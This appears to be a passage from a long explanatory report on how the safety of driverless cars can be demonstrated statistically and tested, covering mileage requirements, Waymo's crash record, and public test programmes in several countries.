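In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock, researchers at the American policy institute RAND Corporation, applied these formulas to driverless cars. They used the US rates for 2013 as benchmarks. Google's fleet of 55 cars had by then driven about 1.3 million miles by themselves.

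| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence, that | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the car's rate is no higher than this, if it has no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| its rate is within 20% of an estimate near this figure | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| its rate is below the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

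The first row uses the rule of three, which assumes no failures, so it is a best case; any real fleet will have some. In the second row, the width of the error bars depends on the number of deaths. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes (1.96 ÷ 0.2)², or about 96 deaths, which would occur over 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The third row allows for the chance that a car looks safer than it is, and also for the chance that a safer car doesn't look safer. If a car really is 20% safer, the test has an 80% chance of detecting it. If the car were only 5% safer, the test would need 215 billion miles.

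A hundred cars running day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before launch. They wanted other test methods, pilot schemes, and regulations designed to change as evidence came in.

The software researcher Derek Jones objected on a mailing list for safety engineers that Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 was an arbitrary choice. A hundred thousand cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability at City St George's, University of London, replied that Kalra and Paddock asked how to decide whether a vehicle should be allowed into mass use at all, but Jones's cars would already be in mass use (Strigini 2025, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*).

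Waymo alone had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost exactly the distance that had seemed out of reach ten years earlier. But it drove most of those miles with paying passengers, after regulators had allowed it to start service.

### Older results on software

Engineers had faced the same problem with aircraft. Regulators want a catastrophic failure of an airliner's flight controls to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years on 1,000 test computers running nonstop.

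In a 1993 paper, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA looked for ways to avoid this much testing and found none. One idea was to track how the failure rate fell as programmers fixed bugs and extrapolate from there, but the extrapolation would have to reach rates far below any that had been measured. Another was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the answer most of them gave. That works only if the versions almost never fail on the same input, and showing this takes about as much testing as showing that a single program almost never fails.

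Bev Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion that year by asking how much a period without failures should increase confidence in a system. Suppose an engineer starts by treating all failure rates as equally plausible. After *n* hours without a failure, the chance that the system will survive another *n* hours is only one half. To be confident that it would survive a billion hours, she would need either billions of hours of testing or very strong reasons for confidence before testing began. Strigini recalls that the test flights before an airliner's certification added almost nothing to the confidence people already claimed, and that their other evidence didn't justify the claim either.

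The target for cars is much easier. At an average speed of 25 mph, the US death rate is one death per 3.6 million hours, nearly 300 times as lenient as the airliner figure. A large robotaxi fleet can collect evidence on that scale within a few years, but a company with a new car and a few dozen prototypes can't.

### Counting injuries instead of deaths

The simplest way to reduce the miles needed is to count events that happen more often. Waymo, which publishes its crash record on its website, estimates that human drivers on the streets where it operates have 3.77 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, and 0.21 with a serious injury or death.

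Suppose Tesla put 1,000 Cybercabs on those streets, each driving 100 miles a day. With no injury crashes, the fleet could show a lower injury crash rate than human drivers within about eight days. For serious injuries it would take under five months, and for deaths about seven and a half years. Even a very good fleet has some injury crashes, most of them minor, so it would need longer than eight days, but probably weeks rather than years.

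This method's weakness is that injuries are only a stand-in for deaths. Software that never tailgates and can't be distracted by a phone will avoid many small collisions, but it might still have a rare fault that shows up only at high speed. A count made up mostly of low-speed crashes could fall by 80% without revealing that fault.

### Adding what is already known

Bayesian methods combine a test result with earlier evidence. Before the test, the engineer writes down how likely she thinks each possibility is. She then adjusts each estimate according to how likely the result would be if that possibility were true.

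Suppose, using invented figures, that simulation and track tests leave an assessor 90% sure that a car is good, with 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, and with a 10% concern that it is bad, with 5 deaths over the same distance. The fleet then drives 50 million miles without a death. The chance of this is 78% for a good fleet and 8% for a bad one, so the assessor's probability that the car is bad falls from 10% to about 1.2%. The rule of three, which ignores the earlier evidence, would only have ruled out rates above 6 deaths per 100 million miles.

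But if the assessor had started at 50%, the same 50 million miles would leave her at 9.5%. Strigini and his colleagues reworked the RAND problem in this way and found that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence before it. A company could therefore get almost any answer it wanted by choosing its starting figure late. This is a reason to write down the starting figure in advance, along with the tests.

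Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles*, took their starting figure from two years of reports to California, up to November 2019, of occasions when a safety driver had to take over. They concentrated on Waymo because it had driven the most. Their method then sets the number of cars, the days of testing for each, and the number of takeovers allowed, balancing the risk that a car that passed is too unreliable against the risk that a car that failed was good enough. A more lenient pass mark reduces the second risk but increases the first, so someone still has to decide which mistake is worse.

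Safety drivers take over often, so takeover rates are easy to estimate, but these rates are a weak guide to crashes. A cautious driver takes over more often than a relaxed one in an identical car.

### Making dangerous moments common

A simulator can produce a billion miles, but most of them would be as uneventful as real ones. Accelerated testing makes the dangerous moments more frequent and then corrects for having done so. Liu's group at Mcity has built its main test on this idea, known to statisticians as importance sampling. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, set out the method. In outline, it works like this:

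1. Record real traffic and build a simulation in which the other road users behave as real ones do. Each dangerous move, such as running a red light, has its real probability, *p*.
2. Find the moments when such a move would threaten the car under test, and raise its probability to a higher figure, *q*.
3. Give each run a weight that starts at 1. Whenever the simulation makes a choice with an altered probability, multiply the weight by the real probability of that choice divided by the altered one.
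4. Add up the weights of the runs that ended in a crash, and divide by the total number of runs.

Suppose a driver runs a red light in front of the car at 1 junction in 10,000, and the testers raise this to 1 in 10. In 10,000 simulated junctions the car meets about 1,000 red-light runners and, say, hits 50 of them. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.1, or 0.001, so the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 10,000, or one crash per 200,000 junctions. At the real rate of red-light running, the testers would have needed about 10 million junctions to see 50 crashes.

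The correction works on average, but it can go badly wrong when the testers misjudge where the danger lies. Suppose the same 10,000 junctions also include one crash in ordinary traffic, with nobody running a light. Its weight is 0.9999 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1, so it counts for more than 1,000 of the other crashes. That one crash raises the estimate more than twentyfold, and another set of 10,000 junctions might not include one like it. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of autonomous-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, and accelerated testing is least efficient for those crashes.

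The simulation also has to model people accurately. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that human drivers in a simulated copy of Mcity's streets crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's real records. That comparison covers people driving among other people, and it is harder to check whether they behave the same way around a car with nobody in it. If the simulation gives an event no chance of happening, weighting the results cannot correct for the omission.

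### What Mcity found

Liu and colleagues tried the method on Autoware.Universe, a free driving system that many researchers use. Autoware drove about 3,500 simulated laps of Mcity in 936 hours of computing and crashed at a rate of 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. They also found faults they had not been looking for. At one small roundabout, the car sometimes froze if another vehicle edged in at a particular position, and Autoware's developers fixed this after hearing about it.

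The result is less impressive as a test of the method, because a few thousand miles of ordinary simulated driving would have shown that a car crashes every 330 miles. The method is useful mainly for measuring cars that drive about as well as people, and this experiment did not include one. The simulation also gave the software the exact location of every other road user, so it left out perception errors like those that preceded the 2018 Uber death.

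Mcity's other test is more like a driving exam. It covers 14 abilities, each with 33 to 99 cases that Liu's group chose from low, medium and high levels of risk. They set the levels by how hard the car would have to brake compared with what human drivers do. The car runs each case three times, and a single collision fails it on that ability. Autoware passed 6 of the 14. When pedestrians crossed away from a crosswalk, it hit them in 79% of runs. It failed the unprotected left turn with collisions in only 2.6% of runs, and a 20-run test would have missed that fault about 60% of the time.

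On the real track, a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving passed all ten cases that the testers had time for, five with a left-turning dummy car and five with a dummy child. Liu and colleagues fairly describe this as a demonstration that the procedure works on a commercial car, but ten passes can't rule out a failure rate of one in four.

### Waymo's record after 271 million miles

The largest body of road evidence comes from Waymo, which compares its driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The figures run to June 2026 and include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

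| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |

The first row comes to about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 at the benchmark rate. That gap is too large to be due to chance. With a generous allowance for luck, the true figure for that much driving might be as high as 8 or 9, still about 85% below the benchmark.

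The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 the benchmark predicts. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169, and those 88 make up nearly half of all its injury crashes. The published table doesn't separate crashes in which the Waymo hit another road user from those in which another road user hit the Waymo.

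Outsiders can check much of this. Waymo takes its crash data from the reports it must send to NHTSA, and anyone can download the crash list and the mileage. Its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals, though in papers by its own staff. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) uses no mileage data and instead compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars, from every company that reports to NHTSA, with the mix for human drivers. Its findings on intersection and single-vehicle crashes are in the same direction as Waymo's, but a mix of crash types can't show whether the total went up or down.

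### Which human drivers

Waymo's measured safety advantage depends heavily on the human drivers it is compared with. Waymo bases its human benchmark on police records from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The weighting is reasonable, since busy districts have more crashes, but it has a large effect. Waymo's own injury rate ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across cities, while the benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Most of the difference between Waymo's 65% improvement in Los Angeles and its 90% improvement in San Francisco comes from the benchmark.

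Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, a national estimate from NHTSA, and raises the crash rate for human drivers to account for them. Without that correction, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The correction may be wrong for particular cities, but it would have to be very wrong to change the overall conclusion.

A more basic mistake is to compare rates that count different things. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Comparing it with 1.9 would make the company look much worse than it is. The death rate of 1.10 has the same problem, so the 270-million-mile requirement is somewhat too strict.

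The average driver may be too low a standard, because the average includes drunk drivers. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. If only a small share of miles are driven drunk, the death rate for sober drivers might be near 0.65 per 100 million miles, and a fleet would need to drive about 460 million miles without a death to show that it was as safe. Nobody publishes how many miles sober drivers cover, so this is only a guess.

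The Waymo and Swiss Re study of 25.3 million miles also compared Waymo's insurance claims with a stricter benchmark, newer cars with modern safety features. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims than those cars, almost as large a gap as against all drivers. Waymo's advantage is therefore unlikely to be due only to the age of the other cars. Taxi and ride-hailing drivers would be another natural comparison, but Waymo says no public data cover them across enough kinds of crash.

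### What the record cannot show about deaths

Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to compare deaths, and it doesn't report them separately. The clean-record formula no longer applies either, because people have died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025 a speeding car ran into a row of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. The Waymo was not at fault, but the crash counts under a rule that ignores fault.

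The 95% upper limit rises from 3 ÷ *n* with no deaths to about 4.7 ÷ *n* with one and 6.3 ÷ *n* with two. Over 271 million miles, the limits for one and two deaths are 1.7 and 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, both above the national rate. The count of deaths alone therefore can't yet rule out that Waymo is worse than average, although the figures for serious injuries make that hard to believe.

Waymo may be able to show that its cars are safer than human drivers sooner than the RAND figures suggest, because those figures assumed a car only 20% better than people. If Waymo's true death rate is a fifth of the national one, about 570 million miles would give it an 87% chance of showing that its rate is below average. Its fleet drove roughly 50 million miles between March and June 2026, and at that pace it would reach 570 million towards the end of 2027. Waymo says it published its benchmark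 for deaths in advance and will make the comparison once it estimates that it has enough miles, which is close to what supporters of fixed plans want.

Waymo also replayed past fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but Waymo ran the test itself, and replaying human crashes doesn't test for new kinds of crashes that software might cause.

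According to Quartz (2026), analysts have raised other limits, including that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets because the company has too few freeway miles, and its cars drove into freeway construction zones in 2026. None of the cities gets much snow. Crash figures also leave out cases where a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone.

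*AI vs. Human Drivers*, by the security writer Schneier, presents two people who compare robotaxis to drug trials and draw opposite conclusions from the same record. A neurosurgeon argued in The New York Times that doctors stop a drug trial early when the benefit is overwhelming, and that robotaxis have reached that point. A writer with a forthcoming book replied that a drug trial with so many deaths would have been halted. This reply overlooks that doctors compare deaths among patients on the drug with deaths among patients who aren't. The neurosurgeon's argument leaves out the rules for stopping early, which researchers normally write before the trial starts. It also generalizes from one company's results to the technology as a whole, though Waymo's miles are no evidence about the Cybercab, which has different sensors and software.

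### Why an update weakens old evidence

Every formula so far assumes that the car stays the same, but robotaxi companies change their software every few weeks or months. Strigini points out that the assumption is normally wrong and is useful mainly for showing how weak the evidence would be even in the best case.

Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because, it argues, dividing them would leave too little data in each group. It notes that safety researchers often pool data this way. The pooled rate shows whether the service has been safer than human drivers so far, but it is a poor way to tell whether the latest release is. If the injury rate had doubled during the last 16 million of the 271 million miles, the pooled rate would have risen only from 0.67 to 0.71.

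Waymo drove about 16 million miles in the eight weeks between the first known school-bus violation and the end of the fix. If a release drives that far without a death, the upper limit on its death rate is still 19 per 100 million miles, about 17 times the national rate. Injury crashes are more common, so they allow a quicker comparison. Over the same distance, human drivers would have about 60 at the benchmark rate, and Waymo would have about 11 at its usual rate. Two months is therefore enough to see whether a new release still has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

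Miles driven before a software update still provide some evidence about the updated car, because most of the software usually carries over. Suppose the assessor whose estimated chance of a bad car had fallen to 1.2% learns that an update has a 5% chance of introducing a serious fault. Her estimate rises to about 6%. It would be at least 5% even if the old version had driven ten billion perfect miles, because those miles can't reveal a fault that wasn't there yet. Getting below 5% requires evidence about the update itself, such as replaying old near misses through the new software or trying it first on a few cars.

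A change in where the car drives has a similar effect. In July 2026 Waymo said it was preparing to run cars without a driver in Denver. Denver gets heavy snow, and the 271 million miles provide almost no direct evidence about driving in snow.

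## What public test programmes have cost and produced

Governments have funded work on how to test driverless cars for about ten years, because companies have little reason to pay for test methods that their rivals can use. Some of this work has been useful, especially in Germany and Japan, but governments have spent far more on test sites and trial services than on developing tests with pass-or-fail criteria. No one has yet worked out how to test a driverless car in snow, which makes Waymo's first winter in Denver harder to judge.

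### American consortia and an old laboratory

The newest American programme is A2SCEND, a consortium that will gather data for the first US standards on how driverless cars perform. NHTSA is contributing $5 million over three years. Its partner is SAE Industry Technologies Consortia (SAE ITC), an affiliate of the engineering society that wrote the 0-to-5 scale of automation. NHTSA says the project should inform a single national standard.

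A2SCEND, a three-year project announced in July 2026, is too new to have produced anything. It would end about six months after NHTSA's January 2029 target for finishing the requirements, so the agency may have to write the tests before it has all the data.

SAE ITC also runs the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme that writes voluntary guidance. In August 2026 the consortium published advice on training remote assistants, such as the one in Michigan who wrongly told a Waymo that a school bus had no signals on. The advice covers qualification, refresher courses and the design of assistants' screens. The announcement (AVSC, 2026) mentions evaluations after training but no passing score.

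Developers hold most of the data on how their cars fail, and they will probably share more of it with an organisation they already work with. The risk is that the companies that must pass the tests also supply most of the evidence on what the tests can reasonably require.

NHTSA can check some of that evidence itself. Its Vehicle Research and Test Center in East Liberty, Ohio, does research on test tracks for new standards and examines cars for defect investigations, including the 2010 investigation of unintended acceleration in Toyotas. The agency's wider research on automated driving includes a "ground-truth" recorder, which logs what was around a car so researchers can compare this with what the software detected. NHTSA (2026) told Congress that it was working on ways to mix virtual and real objects in track tests.

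The most practical result so far is a review of how the old safety standards apply to driverless cars. Its fourth volume covered the remaining 23 standards, and NHTSA is now rewriting several of the reviewed standards. The report to Congress gives no costs, so readers can't tell from it whether the work was good value.

A larger programme has produced less. In 2019 the U.S. Department of Transportation awarded $60 million for road demonstrations, partly to gather safety data that would inform new rules. The Obama administration had planned to spend the money on ten proving grounds, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *USDOT Announces Recipients of $60M in ADS Grants*. Seven years after the awards, NHTSA is still preparing its first notice on how to test driving ability. The demonstrations may have taught local officials a good deal, but they did not lead to a test.

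### Britain's test sites

Britain spent more, mainly on places to test. In November 2016 the government announced £100 million over four years, on condition that industry matched it. It had first asked industry, universities and local councils what they needed, and got 53 responses. The UK government's *UK Testing Ecosystem for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) reports that respondents generally thought new purpose-built sites would attract press coverage but duplicate existing ones, might be obsolete as soon as they opened, and were unlikely to reproduce a busy city.

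The government therefore concentrated the money on existing centres in and between Birmingham and London. The resulting network included instrumented streets in Greenwich and tracks at Millbrook and near Nuneaton. The government's economic argument was that some small companies develop a technology but can't afford to prove it. One respondent estimated that obtaining a vehicle to test a new device cost about £500,000. Under the plan, public money would help to build the sites, and any company could use them on equal terms at market rates.

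Some respondents wanted the programme to feed into approval. One idea was a "digital MoT", named after Britain's annual roadworthiness inspection, which would check that a software update had not made a car worse. That would have helped when updates made old test evidence out of date, but the programme the government described was for test sites. Developers hire the sites, and no British rule yet requires a driverless car to pass a test at any of them.

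The expertise may prove more useful than the tracks. On 5 November 2026 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a standard for showing that simulated tests of driverless cars are trustworthy. Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick, which is in the area where Britain concentrated its spending, co-led the work, according to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*. The UN rules require manufacturers to show that their simulators are credible, so a regulator could use the standard soon. It is unclear how much the £100 million contributed to the standard.

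Project Certus began in 2023 with government funding to develop software that chooses test scenarios. HORIBA MIRA, a British testing company, leads it, and the partners include the carmaker Polestar and Coventry University. The software runs a random sample of scenarios, finds where its predictions of the car's behaviour are least certain, and picks the next batch from there. In one trial, 550 scenarios chosen this way gave a 77% "confidence rating", while 2,500 scenarios spread broadly gave 56%, according to Mobility Engineering's *Sharper Testing Delivers Better AV Performance*.

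The high rating from 550 tests is hard to judge because the article doesn't define it, and the article's author is HORIBA MIRA's technical sales lead. If the rating is the software's estimate of its own confidence, choosing scenarios to reduce its uncertainty will raise the rating whether or not its predictions are right. A better check would be to compare how accurately each method predicts the results of new scenarios that neither has used. According to the article, total test time falls by about 40% while the number of scenarios falls by 78%, presumably because each batch has to wait for the results of the last.

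### Germany: a shared way to describe scenarios

Germany's PEGASUS project ran from 2016 to 2019. The economics ministry paid about €16 million, and carmakers and suppliers brought the total to about €34 million. Volkswagen and the German Aerospace Center led 17 partners in looking for a way to show that a car could drive itself on a motorway.

One of the project's lasting contributions was a way to describe scenarios at three levels of detail. A *functional* scenario describes the situation in general terms, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. A *logical* scenario adds ranges, such as a car speed of 20 to 45 miles per hour and a distance of 10 to 40 metres. A *concrete* scenario fixes one value in each range, such as 25 miles per hour and 20 metres, so that testers can run it. A regulator that wanted to draw its tests at random would publish the logical scenario and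 draw the concrete ones on the day of the test.

UN guidance on testing automated vehicles has adopted these levels. The partners also used and helped develop open file formats for roads and scenarios, which let a company run the same scenario in different simulators. A standards association now maintains the formats, and simulator makers in many countries support them. Of the two successor projects, VVM dealt with city junctions and SET Level with simulation.

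PEGASUS is good evidence that public money can produce a method that competitors share. It doesn't show that the industry would have had no shared method without that money, because the carmakers paid more than half the cost, helped to shape the method and plainly wanted it. A regulator can't determine from the project's results how many failures are too many.

### France: tests the car has not seen

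PRISSMA, a French project that ran from April 2021 to April 2024, studied how to test cars that learn. It had €5 million, according to the French government's *Développement des mobilités routières automatisées et connectées* (2022). UTAC, the firm that tests cars for French type approval, worked on it with public research institutes and the supplier Valeo. The project concentrated on driverless shuttles and delivery robots and was meant to produce a reference method or a label, according to PRISSMA's *The project*.

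Regnier, Piperno and colleagues warned in *Homologation Tests Protocols & Strategy* that a published list of critical scenarios would not work for long, because AI systems would learn it. They suggested that the approval body should at least give manufacturers secret, randomised scenarios at the edge of the operating domain to run on their own test systems. They also designed unfamiliar scenes for the track. In one, two pedestrians cross the road and one stops just before the car would hit him.

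In 2023 UTAC tested a Volkswagen Golf with driver assistance in an unfamiliar scene. The Golf followed another vehicle, which pulled out of the lane to reveal a cyclist. The Golf settled safely behind the bicycle. In *Carrying Out the First Evaluation Test Campaign in a Controlled Environment*, Régnier, Boudali and colleagues judged the test feasible and worth proposing.

That shows that testers can stage such a scene, but it is hardly evidence about overfitting, which means doing well on known tests and worse on new ones. According to the project, the Golf's predictive speed control used no machine learning. To detect overfitting, testers need to compare a car's results on scenes its makers have practised with and on scenes they haven't. PRISSMA had the budget for only two or three vehicles. It tested three, and only the delivery robot was designed to drive itself without a person in charge.

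The project also shows why pass marks need to be set before testing. UTAC ran the Golf ten times in each of two scenes, changing details such as the speed and position of the obstacle. The car failed once in one scene and twice in the other, but the summary table lists both sets as successful. The report gives no pass mark for a set of ten, so a reader can't tell whether eight out of ten was judged good enough before the runs or afterwards. Two failures in ten are consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

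In 2024 UTAC drove a prototype Renault Zoe towards a stationary car on a motorway's emergency lane. It reported ten measured runs in very severe conditions, of which the Zoe failed five. In one failure the Zoe's laser sensor was muddy, and in another the parked car was at an angle. The Zoe handled the standard version of the scene, so a fixed test would have missed these weaknesses. The team had picked the ten runs from many more, of which the Zoe passed over 90%, according to Piperno, Dessaint and colleagues in *Carrying Out the Second Evaluation Test Campaign in a Controlled Environment*.

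One pair of runs had the same planned speed, overlap with the parked car and caution setting. The Zoe failed when the parked car stood alone and passed when a pedestrian stood beside it. The pedestrian may have made the obstacle easier to detect, or the Zoe may fail that scene half the time anyway, and one run of each is too few to tell.

Another part of PRISSMA compared real fog with simulated fog, which may be more useful to regulators. Researchers photographed pedestrians in a chamber that can produce artificial fog, made simulated versions of the same scenes, and ran a widely used detection program on both. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the program scored 0.93 on real images and 0.92 on simulated ones in clear weather. In the densest fog, it scored 0.29 on real images and 0.35 on simulated ones. The simulation therefore overstated the program's performance in the more dangerous conditions,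 which an approval authority would want to know before accepting a company's simulated miles.

STRMTG, the French state body that sets the standards for demonstrating the safety of automated transport systems and accredits their assessors, took part in PRISSMA. According to *Evaluer et homologuer des systèmes de mobilité automatisés et autonomes* (Arbaretier, Bohn and colleagues, 2024), those assessors examine the whole service, including the route, roadside equipment and remote supervision, before it opens. They could apply PRISSMA's methods without waiting for the UN. But in 2024 no UN or Euro NCAP working group was writing tests for overfitting, and Piperno and colleagues expected discussions with governments and carmakers to take a long time.

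France spent much more on putting vehicles on roads. The same government strategy lists €42 million for 16 trials and €200 million for a programme of pilot services. One group of trials, SAM, ended after four years with the launch of the first such services, according to IRT SystemX's *Autonomous vehicle*. The trials were demonstrations that gave operators experience on real routes but did not set a standard for other vehicles to meet.

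### Japan, Singapore and South Korea

Japanese research has had the most direct effect on regulation. Japan's industry ministry has funded SAKURA, a research programme on safety scenarios, since 2018, and carmakers have worked on the same questions. This work contributed to a model of a competent driver in UN Regulation No. 157, which the UN forum adopted in 2020 for systems that keep a car in its lane in slow motorway traffic.

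In the model, another car starts to cut in. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge that this is dangerous and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then reaches nearly full braking within 0.6 seconds. At 60 km/h, her car travels about 19 metres before she begins to brake. The regulation uses the model as guidance on which collisions an automated system should avoid. A company can calculate whether the modelled driver would avoid a collision in each cut-in, but it can't do this for the "competent and careful" driver in the 2026 rules, which is undefined. The model covers only a few motorway situations, and not how to pass a cyclist or when to wait for a school bus.

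Singapore's transport authority and Nanyang Technological University set up a research centre in 2016, and a publicly backed test circuit with traffic lights, bus stops and a rain machine opened the following year. A company has to pass an assessment there before it tests its vehicles on public roads, and harder stages follow. Singapore doesn't routinely publish the results, so outsiders can't tell how many vehicles have failed or whether those that passed drove better afterwards.

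South Korea opened K-City, a mock town for testing driverless cars, in 2018. It cost about ₩12.5 billion ($11 million) and belongs to the public body that also tests ordinary cars for the government, which makes it easy to turn research into official tests. But a much larger national programme, worth about ₩1.1 trillion from 2021 to 2027, pays mainly to develop the technology.

### Beside what developers spend

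| Programme | Public money | Main product | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2SCEND (United States) | $5 million, 2026–2029 | None yet | NHTSA plans to use the data |
| Road demonstrations (United States) | $60 million, awarded in 2019 | Trials and data | No federal driving test so far |
| Test sites (Britain) | £100 million over four years from 2016 | Tracks and instrumented streets | Developers hire them |
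| PEGASUS (Germany) | About €16 million, 2016–2019 | Scenario method | Carmakers and UN guidance |
| PRISSMA (France) | €5 million, 2021–2024 | Proposed tests, fog results | No official test by 2024 |
| K-City (South Korea) | About ₩12.5 billion, opened in 2018 | Mock town | Developers and government testers |

Developers spend far more than public test programmes. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, its robotaxi company, before it stopped funding the service in December 2024. Waymo raised $5.6 billion in a single round in autumn 2024. GM lost about $3.5 billion on Cruise in 2023, or nearly $10 million a day, which is about twice A2SCEND's three-year budget.

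Most of that money went on engineers, vehicles and computing, and companies don't publish how much they spend on testing, so the comparison can't show that public programmes are too small. Writing a test method also costs the same however many companies use it. PEGASUS and the Japanese driver model cost little compared with Cruise, but they have had wide influence.

Large private budgets haven't guaranteed good testing either. In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco hit a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The car had not detected her underneath. California suspended the company's permits.

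### Crash ratings

NHTSA has published crash-test ratings since the late 1970s. It buys cars from dealers and pays laboratories to crash them, so manufacturers don't choose the car or the tester.

In 1994 the agency checked the scores against real head-on collisions between cars of similar weight. Drivers of cars with good scores were about 20–25% less likely to die than drivers of cars with poor scores. This strongly supports the ratings, although the agency was assessing its own programme. Nobody yet has this kind of evidence for a driving test. The agency could collect it because thousands of people die in head-on collisions, whereas driverless fleets have had very few deaths.

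The ratings also became less useful as cars improved. By the early 2000s most new cars earned four or five stars, so buyers could hardly tell them apart by rating. NHTSA made the tests harder from the 2011 model year.

Insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They gain when cars are safer and have no reason to favour carmakers. In 2012 the institute began crashing cars into a barrier at the front corner on the driver's side. Carmakers strengthened their designs and scores improved. In 2016 it ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that all had top marks on the driver's side. Only one would have earned top marks on both. Although the institute's scoring did not depend on carmakers' money, several companies had strengthened mainly the side it tested.

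In Europe, governments, motoring clubs and insurers back Euro NCAP. Carmakers can pay to have their own models tested, but Euro NCAP sets the test and publishes the result, and a company that dislikes its score can't get a Euro NCAP rating elsewhere. Evidence from real crashes also supports the ratings. In 2010 the Swedish researchers Anders Kullgren, Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall found that people in five-star cars had a much lower risk of fatal injury than people in two-star cars.

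### Testing firms that carmakers pay

Under European type approval, a carmaker could shop around for both a testing firm and an authority. Carmakers paid the testing firms directly, which gave the firms a commercial reason to be easy to work with, although it is hard to show that this made any particular test result wrong. UTAC does this testing for carmakers and also does publicly funded research such as PRISSMA.

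After the Volkswagen emissions scandal broke in 2015, the European Commission proposed ending direct payments from carmakers to testing firms. The law that followed, Regulation 2018/858, did not end them. From September 2020 it required stricter audits of testing firms and required each country to check at least one car already on sale for every 40,000 new vehicles registered the year before. A country that registers 2.8 million vehicles a year must therefore make at least 70 checks. The Commission can also test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine a company up to €30,000 per vehicle.

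These reforms left the first test much as it was and added a second one that the carmaker doesn't control. The scandal supports that choice, because the road measurements that exposed Volkswagen were also outside the company's control. A non-profit group paid well under $100,000 for them.

New diesel cars now emit much less on the road than new ones did in 2015, but the checks are only one possible reason. The EU introduced its road emissions test in the same period, and prosecutors fined Volkswagen and other companies billions. The figures can't separate these causes or show what would have happened if the payments had stopped.

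### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its checks. From 2009 it authorised a unit inside Boeing to approve much of the company's own work on the agency's behalf. Boeing paid and managed the unit's engineers.

Boeing wrote certification plans for the 737 MAX, describing how it would show that each part of the aircraft met the rules. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 plans to Boeing. In a survey Boeing ran that year, 39% of the respondents who did this delegated work said they perceived undue pressure.

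The software behind both crashes was originally designed to move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. Boeing later increased this to 2.5 degrees so that the software would also work at low speed. Reviews after the crashes found that the FAA had too little information about the stronger version and that Boeing had not fully reassessed the danger. A government engineer could have made the same mistake if she had only Boeing's description of the older version.

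The case is still evidence against letting a company manage its own checkers, because pressure from managers makes people less likely to ask for the missing information. Boeing's unit would have failed all three parts of NASA's definition of independence, since its members worked for the developer, answered to its managers and were paid by it. But flying became much safer during decades when delegation was in place, so delegation alone can't be enough to cause disasters.

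In 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that ending delegation and doing all the work itself would take the agency about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules in 2020. The FAA now approves the individual engineers who act for it, managers may not interfere with them, and manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical software.

Driverless cars would pose the same staffing problem. A government that wanted its own employees to test every model and update would need to compete with Waymo for engineers, and A2SCEND's annual budget of less than $2 million would pay for only a handful of them. The government could afford to test a few cars bought or selected without warning, which is how crash ratings and the EU's new checks work.

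### Why the comparisons are weak

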